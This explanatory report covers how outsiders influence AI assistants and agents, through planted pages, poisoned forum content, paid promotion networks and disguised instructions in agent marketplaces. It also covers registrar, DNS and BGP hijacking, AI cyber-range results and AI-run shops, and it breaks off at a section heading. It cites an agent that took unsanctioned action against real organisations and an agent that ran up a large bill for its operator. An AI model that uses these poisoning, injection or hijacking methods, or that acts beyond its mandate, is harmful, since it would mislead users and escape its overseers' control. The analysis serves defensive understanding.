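Outsiders can steer AI assistants, but not reliably. One planted page changed two chatbots' answers about a subject that nobody else had covered, and eight of nine assistants in a recent test cited articles from a paid promotion network in China. Badges, sales phrases and how quickly a seller replies also influence shopping agents' choices. But assistants differ so much in their sources and preferences that a seller recommended by one may not appear in another's answers.

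### From a question to an answer

An assistant can answer from what its model learned in training, or it can search the web first. A search usually takes four steps, and an outside website can influence some of them more than others:

| Step | What the assistant does | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Form queries | Turns the user's question into one or more searches | Very little, beyond guessing the wording and using it on a page |
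| Retrieve pages | Collects results from a search engine or its own index | Whether a page is there to find, and on which site |
| Select passages | Keeps the text that seems to fit the question | How directly the page answers it |
| Write the answer | Combines the passages, often with references | The claims and phrases that the model may repeat |

A site ranked twelfth in a list of links gets few visitors, but an assistant may still read it and use it in an answer. A seller therefore mainly needs to be among the pages retrieved. *AgenticGEO* (2026) describes this as a shift from prominence in a ranking to inclusion in the answer. Users are also less likely to notice that a site is unfamiliar, because the assistant combines its claims with those of other sites and shows the site only as a reference.

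Writing web pages for AI assistants is called generative engine optimisation, after the 2023 paper *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* by Aggarwal and colleagues. They reported that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. That figure covers only what happens after a page has been retrieved. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that most experiments of this kind start with a fixed set of pages and don't test whether the rewritten page would still be retrieved. A new domain without links may never be retrieved, however well written its pages are.

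According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), research has since moved on to software that rewrites pages automatically, competition between rival optimisers, and ways of detecting optimised text.

### What a single planted page can do

BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which cited an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Gemini then presented him as a talented hot dog eater. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was checking a tip that people across the internet were influencing assistants this way. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the trick took about 20 minutes and that search interest in the topic was flat. His page therefore had almost no competition, so the test is weak evidence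 about subjects that thousands of pages cover.

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese television programme, broadcast in March 2026, that showed a promotion service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. This is more worrying than the hot dog example because a product category normally has real competitors. But the programme showed an attempt that worked and gave no failure rate.

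*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a long report. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the searches kept returning the same few forum threads, videos and wiki pages, which almost anyone can add to. Running many searches therefore gave users less variety, and less protection, than one might expect. The researchers simulated a short promotional addition to one such page by changing only what the agent received, not the live web.

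The agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, 38% to 51% of their reports mentioned the promoted name. The overall chance is the product of the two:

chance of a mention = chance of retrieval × chance of a mention once retrieved

That puts it between about 22% and 39%. In a separate test on questions about medical supplements, the reports recommended a fake compound 10% of the time.

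The tests used open research systems. The researchers couldn't run the full test on OpenAI's or Google's versions without planting text on the real web, though 12.1% of the pages Gemini's version cited were also ones that users can write on. Human moderators might have removed the additions. One supplements forum changed its moderation after publicity about the research because it recognised that it was already a target. Excluding all pages that users can write on blocked the attack but made the reports worse, because forums often have the only first-hand accounts of a product.

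### A network that sells recommendations

Tang and colleagues investigated a business that does this at scale. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor, identified the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in the same way. They found 3,755 accounts on three content platforms, analysed 1,985 of them, and counted 466,357 promotional articles, many of which ranked the client first. The typical account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, had nine followers, so the articles can hardly have been meant for its regular readers.

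The researchers then put ten buyers' questions to nine assistants, usually three times each. It is hard to tell whether a page came from the network, so they used three definitions. The first counts pages by a known network account, and the second adds apparent copies on other sites. The third adds every page that names the client, including genuine reviews. These are the shares of cited pages for the nine questions about products and services:

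| Assistant | Network account | Plus apparent copies | Plus any page naming the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Wenxin's figures are probably high because it relies heavily on Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns. ChatGPT's figure is above zero only under the loosest definition, and honest coverage could account for all of it.

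In a second set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's client in 52% and the leading brand in the category in 68%. That is a good result for lesser-known brands, but how much the articles contributed is unknown because nobody measured how often the assistants named these brands before their campaigns. Clients that published more articles were not named more often. The assistants also did some checking. When the researchers asked about a stock-advice firm that a regulator had penalised, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty, even though the network had published articles defending the firm.

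Link builders need many websites, but this vendor used accounts on platforms that assistants already search. An agent seeking influence this way would need hundreds of accounts but might not need to register a single domain name. The platforms can close those accounts, and Tang and colleagues recommend judging them by how they coordinate, because the articles themselves change quickly. Rankings made up 50% of the network's main Bilibili articles in December 2025 but, after the March broadcast, fell to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common.

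### The same question, different sources

Even a successful campaign may reach only some users. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots, three times each, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared 5.4% of the domains they displayed, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. A seller who wants to appear in both therefore has to influence two largely separate sets of websites.

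The assistants also varied in how firmly they made recommendations. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. If a planted claim made it into an answer, ChatGPT's confident wording could make it more harmful.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions through the API and the ordinary chat page within a second of each other, and the displayed domains overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Tang and colleagues tested both assistants through APIs, so their figures for these two may not describe what ordinary users saw.

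### What sways a shopping agent

A shopping agent goes a step further and chooses the product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so that any effect on the agent's choice had to come from those changes. They then estimated a coefficient b for each feature. If an agent would otherwise pick a product with probability s, the new probability is:

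new probability = s × e^b ÷ (1 − s + s × e^b)

For a product that an agent would normally pick 10% of the time, the estimates imply:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price cut by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moved from bottom to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
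| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A 10% price cut affected the agent's choice much less than a badge or a better position did, and telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. The company that runs the marketplace controls both badges and positions, so it, or the company that runs the assistant, has more power over an agent's choice than most sellers do.

Sellers can still improve their wording. The researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most of the gain came from a quarter of the cases, including a phone cover whose share rose by 23.6 points. The other rewrites had no clear effect. Only one seller in each test had this help. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and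 Guo, 2026) describes earlier work suggesting that when several sellers manipulate their pages, recommendations can fall for all of them.

Buecheler and colleagues measured how much sales phrases are worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the additions looked equally powerful when prices were equal, with the model choosing the product at least 95% of the time for each, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

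Some of these sentences are useful if they are true. A sensible shopper might pay more for headphones that 10,000 customers had chosen, but the agent in this test could not check the claim. The main models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

### When sellers have agents too

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The tests used up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Some businesses tried fake awards, made-up reviews, scare stories about rivals or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts. These tactics often worked on GPT-4o and two small open models,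 and the disguised instructions sometimes diverted all of those models' payments.

Speed had a larger effect than any of these tricks had on the better models. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever took the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A shopkeeper who answers messages by hand after closing time would lose almost every such sale to a competitor's agent. This is one of the clearest advantages that experiments have found for AI sellers, but it wouldn't last long if every business had an agent. A marketplace could also remove it by holding every offer for a minute and presenting them together.

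In Microsoft's market, a business's position in the search results had little effect on the better models' choices, whereas position had a large effect in the mock shop. GPT-4.1 was tested in both experiments, so the difference doesn't come from the model alone. Agents in Microsoft's market could ask businesses for details before deciding, which may have made them rely less on the order of the list.

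These preferences can change when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent in the mock shop switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. A seller who tailors its listings to one model may have to redo them after the next update.

### Planting political claims

The best-known case of alleged mass planting concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of 450 answers. It tested each chatbot on 15 claims, using three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from somebody who wanted to spread it.

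Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged this finding in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots with their own questions and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. They also criticised NewsGuard for generalising from a small set of prompts, some of which were designed to elicit falsehoods. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly where reliable sources have published little.

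A later audit supports the idea that the wording of the question matters. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. Content linked to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers overall. It appeared in about a tenth of the answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of the answers to malicious ones. The audit counted citations of a wider group of sources, so it doesn't settle which of the earlier figures is right.

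The explanation based on gaps in coverage fits the hot dog test well. It is also more useful for judging what an agent could achieve, because it implies that a million pages on a well-covered subject may affect chatbots' answers less than one page on a neglected subject. None of these audits shows that the network changed what the models learned in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim it has just found.

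### Addresses that don't exist

An assistant sometimes directs users to a web address that nobody has registered. Anyone can buy the name and receive those users without influencing the assistant. In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 domains, and 33 of them (34%) did not belong to the brand. Five belonged to other businesses, and the other 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. If all 28 had been available .com names, they would have cost about $313 at the November 2026 price.

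In 2025, the search marketing firm Ahrefs found that about 1% of the pages people opened from ChatGPT did not exist, compared with 0.15% from Google. Most broken links are less dangerous than the wrong domains Netcraft found, because the missing page is on a real site whose owner controls the address.

Coding assistants make a similar mistake with software packages, the pieces of code that programmers download from public libraries. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. An attacker needs the same invented name to come up again, and it often does. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names appeared in all ten repetitions.

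Publishing a package is usually free, so this route is cheaper than buying domains. A researcher at Lasso Security uploaded an empty package under a name that chatbots had invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

Newer assistants probably make this mistake less often, because they can look up an address or package before recommending it. The rates above come from models released up to 2025, so they are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. But checking only that a name exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered it, so the assistant also has to check who owns the name, how old it is and whether anyone else uses it.

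### Naming systems for agents

To deal directly with a bakery's agent, a customer's agent needs to find the right address and confirm that nobody is impersonating the bakery. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) compares two proposals for doing this that build on the DNS.

DNS-AID (DNS for AI Discovery) gives each agent a name under its owner's domain. A DNS record for that name lists the agent's address and other details a visitor needs to connect. The design requires DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that reveals whether someone has altered a DNS answer. Another record identifies the certificate the agent should present, so an impostor at a different server can't easily take its place.

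Agent Name Service, which GoDaddy has promoted and made available since late 2025, also starts from a domain name. The operator registers the agent with a separate registry, which checks that the operator controls the domain. A visiting agent uses DNS records and information from the registry to confirm which agent it has reached.

Both systems can show that an agent belongs to whoever controls a particular domain but, like a website's certificate, they don't show that this person is honest. A fraudster whose own domain name resembles the bakery's would pass every check. An honest owner's agent may also be incompetent or following instructions that an outsider has slipped into it.

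*Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes vouching for how an agent behaves as an unsolved problem. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent's claimed abilities may differ from its real ones. It proposes signed statements from outside auditors and reputation scores. Both papers promote NANDA, their authors' own index of agents. Reputation scores would also give sellers one more thing to manipulate. Still, an auditor who has tested an agent has information about its behaviour that a DNS record cannot contain.

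Few agents seem to use these systems yet. Seethiraju and colleagues found so little data on live agents that they estimated the size of the necessary records from 119,757 ordinary API addresses and 62,739 listings of tools for AI applications. They calculated that the records would fit in a single DNS reply of about 1,026 bytes, below the recommended limit of 1,232. This shows that the DNS could carry them. The researchers have an interest in that result because they work for Verisign, which runs .com.

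A verified name would at least let an assistant recognise a seller that had cheated its users and refuse to deal with it again. That would be a serious penalty for a firm with years of good reviews, but a new seller could buy another name for about $11.

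## Could an AI system take over names or routes that belong to others?

An AI system could probably take over some poorly protected domain names, mostly by getting into the registrar accounts that control them, but the owners would usually get them back within hours or days. Registries, certificate authorities and large networks are harder to break into, though tests in 2026 have made that difficulty less reassuring.

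People have carried out such takeovers for years, at every point in the chain:

| Point of control | What an intruder gains | Past case | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar account | The name itself, and usually its website and email | *The New York Times*, 2013 | Hours |
| DNS provider | The power to send a name's visitors elsewhere | Curve Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange, 2022 | Hours |
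| Registry | The power to redirect any name under its top-level domain | The Greek registry, 2019 | Intruders still had access five days after the registry disclosed the breach |
| Certificate authority | Valid certificates for other people's sites | DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, 2011 | About seven weeks for a false Google certificate |
| BGP routing | Traffic meant for somebody else's addresses | Amazon's DNS service, 2018 | About two hours |

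### Getting into a registrar account

In *Domijn*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026) studied the security of ten companies that sell names under .nl, the Dutch country domain. They chose the most popular sellers that let anyone sign up online, which together handled about 38% of the roughly 9,000 most visited .nl names. They did not name the sellers, and they attacked only accounts they had opened themselves.

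They first estimated how many account passwords had already leaked. Of the email addresses listed publicly for these names, 54% appeared in a known data breach, and 56% of those addresses were in a breach that included passwords. Earlier research suggests that 7% to 25% of leaked passwords still work, which gives:

0.54 × 0.56 × 0.07 to 0.25 = about 2% to 8% of names

That would be 180 to 720 of the 9,000 names. The researchers could not check this estimate without breaking into strangers' accounts.

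A stolen password is not enough to get into an account that also requires a temporary code from the owner's phone. All ten sellers offered such codes, but only two made a second login step compulsory. Only two limited the number of wrong guesses at a code for each account. Three limited them for each internet address, which an attacker can change, and five set no limit that the researchers could detect. Without a limit, an attacker with the password would have had a better than even chance of guessing a code within an hour. None of the ten warned the account holder about failed attempts.

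The help desks did better. The researchers phoned four of them, posing as a customer who hadn't received a password-reset email, and failed every time. One company refused to do anything without a customer number, one asked them to call back from the phone number on file, and two asked for a copy of an identity card. This was an improvement on 2017, when an earlier study found that a caller could achieve a lot.

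The researchers stopped there because sending a forged identity card would have been illegal. But seven of the ten sellers rely at least partly on a copy of an identity document to decide who gets back into an account, and one of them wanted only the name to be visible on it. AI tools that produce convincing documents and voices would be most useful at this step, so the four failed calls are weak evidence of how the help desks would handle such fakes.

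After the tests, the researchers reported the problem to the eight sellers that did not limit code guesses per account. Three confirmed receiving the message, and none said it had fixed the problem. The results may be better than average, because the Netherlands scores highly in international cyber security comparisons. But the study could not test the specialist or in-house registrars where most large Dutch institutions keep their main names.

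### Why account recovery matters more than cryptography

An attacker who logs in to a domain's registrar account can take over the name without breaking any encryption. DNSSEC's digital signatures reveal whether an outsider has altered a DNS answer, but anyone logged in to the account can switch DNSSEC off or replace the signing keys with their own, which would produce valid signatures. They can also obtain a valid certificate for the name.

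Van Hove and colleagues found a small example while setting up their accounts. They asked one seller how to change an outdated DNSSEC record, and its staff switched DNSSEC off without checking the researchers' identities.

A registry lock is therefore the best defence against a stolen login, because changes have to be confirmed outside the account. When attackers used a reseller's login to redirect *The New York Times* in 2013, the registrar reported that some of the other names they targeted were locked and were not affected. The .nl registry offers a lock under which its staff phone the owner before making a change, but none of the ten sellers supported it. Without the lock, a change takes effect almost immediately and the owner gets an email about it.

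The main defences differ a lot in how widely they are used:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lock | Changes ordered from a stolen registrar account | Changes made at a separate DNS provider | About a quarter of the world's 2,000 largest companies in 2024 |
| DNSSEC | False DNS answers from outsiders | Changes by anyone who controls the account | Roughly 4% of .com names, but over 60% of .nl names |
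| Public certificate logs | Certificates issued in secret | Misuse before the owner notices | Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018 |
| Signed route origins | Announcements by a network that doesn't hold the addresses | Announcements that falsely name the right network as the origin | Over half of routes for older-style (IPv4) addresses since May 2024 |

The registry lock figure comes from CSC, which sells these locks and serves large companies as a registrar. Small firms almost certainly use them less. DNSSEC is common under .nl partly because the registry gave registrars a discount for signed names, whereas a .com owner usually has to choose it and set it up.

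The certificate logs are a response to the DigiNotar case, in which intruders issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Nobody outside DigiNotar could see that these certificates existed until an Iranian user's browser raised a warning. A company that checks the public logs can now find a false certificate for its name within hours.

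### Diverting traffic

An attacker can hijack a route without access to the victim's accounts. In 2018, attackers got other networks to accept false routes to some of Amazon's DNS servers. They answered lookups for MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site, with the address of a copy, and stole about $150,000. Visitors saw a certificate warning, which some ignored.

Later attackers learned to obtain a valid certificate during the hijack. In response, since September 2025 certificate authorities have had to check from several places on the internet that an applicant controls a name, because a false route often reaches only part of the network.

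Signed route origins let the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that don't match. This would probably have stopped most of the false routes of 2018. An attacker can get around signed origins by announcing a path that appears to end at the right network. A newer kind of record addresses this by listing each network's legitimate providers, but few networks publish one yet.

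Attackers can also get in by deceiving people. LACNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, describes a short hijack in July 2025 that combined a technical attack with deception of a provider's staff. The attackers exploited weaknesses in how the provider took on new customers and, as with registrar accounts, got past a check on who the customer was. The first report came from a user whose emails were accepted by the server but never arrived.

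### An agent tries to join a practice network

One AI agent has tried, with poor results, to join DN42, a hobbyist network that imitates the internet's backbone. Members use DN42 to practise running BGP and DNS, which the internet also runs on. A participant describes the attempt in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026).

On 9 May 2026, an account calling itself "a friendly AI agent" asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It said its instructions stopped it from writing code in repositories, the shared folders where members register. The administrators told it to read the guide and ask its operator for permission. It later submitted a registration request and set up servers at Amazon. Members then misled it and gave it nonsense tasks. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours, and Amazon billed the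 operator $6,531.30.

Another agent had tried about two months earlier and got slightly further. It submitted a correct registration, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table, so it never connected to the other networks.

Lan Tian's account is one-sided and told for fun, and one member suspected that the May "agent" was a person running a scam. Neither agent was trying to hijack anything. Still, writing a registration form was the easy part. On the real internet, a newcomer also has to get a network number from an address registry and find a provider willing to carry its routes. An agent with a convincing company behind it might manage this, but it would need money and other people's cooperation.

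### How good are AI systems at breaking in?

AI systems have improved quickly at attacking company networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network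 in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI therefore built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research department.

Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

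| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At these prices, an attacker could try to break into 100 networks for less than $17,000, so cost would deter almost no one. The price doesn't indicate how many attempts on real networks would succeed.

AI systems would probably succeed less often outside the test. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems first, but a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. OpenAI's safeguards, which would be on for an ordinary customer, were disabled. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can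 reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

Safeguards offer less protection once people can download similar models, because they can then remove the safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and AISI has since measured narrower gaps. Those later measurements cover progress up to February 2026, so they don't show how soon open models will match the Astra results. An attack can also happen without a malicious user. In one of AISI's own tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

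### What this means for registries and backbone operators

The simulated networks resemble the office networks of a registry or a backbone operator more than the systems that run the DNS or BGP. The results are relevant because intruders often start in the office. At DigiNotar, for example, investigators found that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to all of them. Zero Energy tests whether a model can get that kind of control.

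A well-run operator keeps its office network separate from its critical systems. Certificate authorities keep their most important keys offline, and a registry accepts changes to a name through its registrar and records each one. AISI has not published a test on a simulated registry or backbone network, so there is no measured success rate for these further steps. A model trained mostly on ordinary computers may also perform less well on the specialised software that many backbone routers run, although this obstacle could disappear quickly.

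The biggest difference between taking over a name or route and breaking into a company's files may be that outsiders can see the takeover. An intruder can read files for months without anyone noticing, but a false route or DNS record has to reach other people's computers to work. Researchers and security firms continuously record routes and DNS answers from many places. An attacker can lower the risk of detection by deceiving only some users or regions, but this also limits what the attack can achieve.

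### Flaws in shared software

A flaw in widely used DNS or routing software could affect many operators at once. The networking writer benjojo described an accident on 2 June 2023 in which a small Brazilian network announced a route containing corrupted data. Many routers passed the data on unchanged, but Juniper routers tried to read it, reported an error and closed the BGP connection on which it had arrived. This cut some networks off from parts of the internet. An attacker who found a similar flaw could cause the same disruption deliberately.

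AI models are getting better at finding flaws in real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. DNS servers and routers are off-the-shelf products too, so models can probably find flaws in them, but a score for products in general doesn't show how many.

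Defenders can run the same models, with the advantage of access to their own code and settings. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its research platform for security problems. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if operators install the fix. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. This is hard for backbone operators, because updating a router can interrupt their customers' traffic. AI probably helps attackers most between the release of a fix and its installation, since a model can compare the old and new software to find the flaw.

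### Local and lasting damage

Some operators are so large that a break-in at one of them could affect a whole country. It takes more than 300 companies to cover 90% of the popular .nl names, but the largest handles about 22% of them, or some 2,000 names. Every .com name depends on Verisign, the registry for .com. In 2016, attackers flooded the DNS provider Dyn with traffic. They didn't take over any names, but Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for much of a day.

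Most known hijacks ended quickly because somebody noticed and an operator could undo them. A registry can restore its records from a backup, and networks can filter out a false route within minutes of agreeing that it is false. The known cases may give too favourable a picture because they exclude any hijack that nobody noticed.

The consequences can last much longer than the hijack. Stolen cryptocurrency rarely comes back, and a certificate obtained in an hour can remain valid for up to 200 days unless the authority revokes it. Van Hove and colleagues cite a case in which somebody deceived a registrar and then gained access to the victim's entire cloud infrastructure, so getting the domain name back would not by itself have removed the intruder. They place the likely harm of a takeover between that of a flood attack, which ends when the traffic stops, and that of ransomware, which can destroy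 the victim's files.

Hijacking is more useful for theft than for holding on to infrastructure, because the owners will try to take back what they lost. Two hours of someone else's traffic may be enough for a criminal with an AI agent. An AI system that needed its own address would do better to buy an unregistered name for about $11, since nobody would be trying to reclaim it.

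## Can AI agents run online businesses better than people do?

No published trial shows an AI agent running a business more profitably than a competent person would. Agents can choose stock, set prices, hire staff and answer customers for months, and one small office shop run by an agent became mostly profitable. But the two larger businesses in these trials, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, had lost much of their starting money when journalists last reported their balances. AI companies are competing more successfully through assistants that answer questions that used to send people to websites.

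The best-documented trials involve physical shops. A web shop avoids some of their costs, such as rent, but it still has to choose products, set prices and keep customers happy.

### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with the customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

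The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. After an employee questioned giving staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

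Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions were to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds.

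This is the best financial result from any of the real shops, but the conditions were easy. The customers worked in the building, and Anthropic mentions no rent, wages or AI fees among the shop's costs. People also delivered the goods, approved purchases and stopped the agents from making bad deals, including a contract for onions that would have broken US law. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* separately tested an agent in their newsroom. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

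The sums involved are small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 from seven vending machines, and notes that this is not profit. By June 2026 the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, was much more confident, saying of the office vending business that he didn't think "humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). He gave no financial accounts to support this, and Andon Labs has since begun offering its agent platform to other businesses.

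### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs set a harder task in 2026, when it put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna was told to make a profit, although the founders mainly wanted to find out what agents can and can't do.

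The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had found decorators, chosen the stock, and interviewed and hired two people, but it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders had to sign the lease and help with permits. Later mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale.

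After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales therefore averaged roughly $130 a day. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent had also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

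The $40,000 fall in the budget probably understates the loss. A rough estimate from the published figures, assuming one clerk for eight hours a day at $23 an hour, looks like this:

| Item | Over five months |
|---|---|
| Revenue | About $20,000 |
| AI fees | About $20,000 |
| Rent | $37,500 |
| Wages for one clerk | About $28,000 |
| Loss, before paying for any stock | About $65,000 |

Andon Labs therefore seems to pay some of these costs separately. The AI fees alone were as large as the revenue, so the shop would have made no profit even if the rent, staff and goods had been free. The fees come to $48,000 a year, which may not be far below the salary of a human shop manager.

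A human manager might have lost money too, since many new shops do, and nobody opened a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. But some of the mistakes are hard to excuse, such as Luna charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

The shop also depended on its staff more than its publicity suggests. One clerk said "it's almost like I'm running the store", with the AI following a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy. People reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

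Some of the early customers came out of curiosity. Luna concedes this in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, and predicts that the shop will fail if it offers nothing beyond novelty. By September, the curiosity seemed to have worn off. One reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, and another learned that two customers had come in during the past hour and bought nothing. Both reports appear in Slashdot's summary.

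### A café in Stockholm

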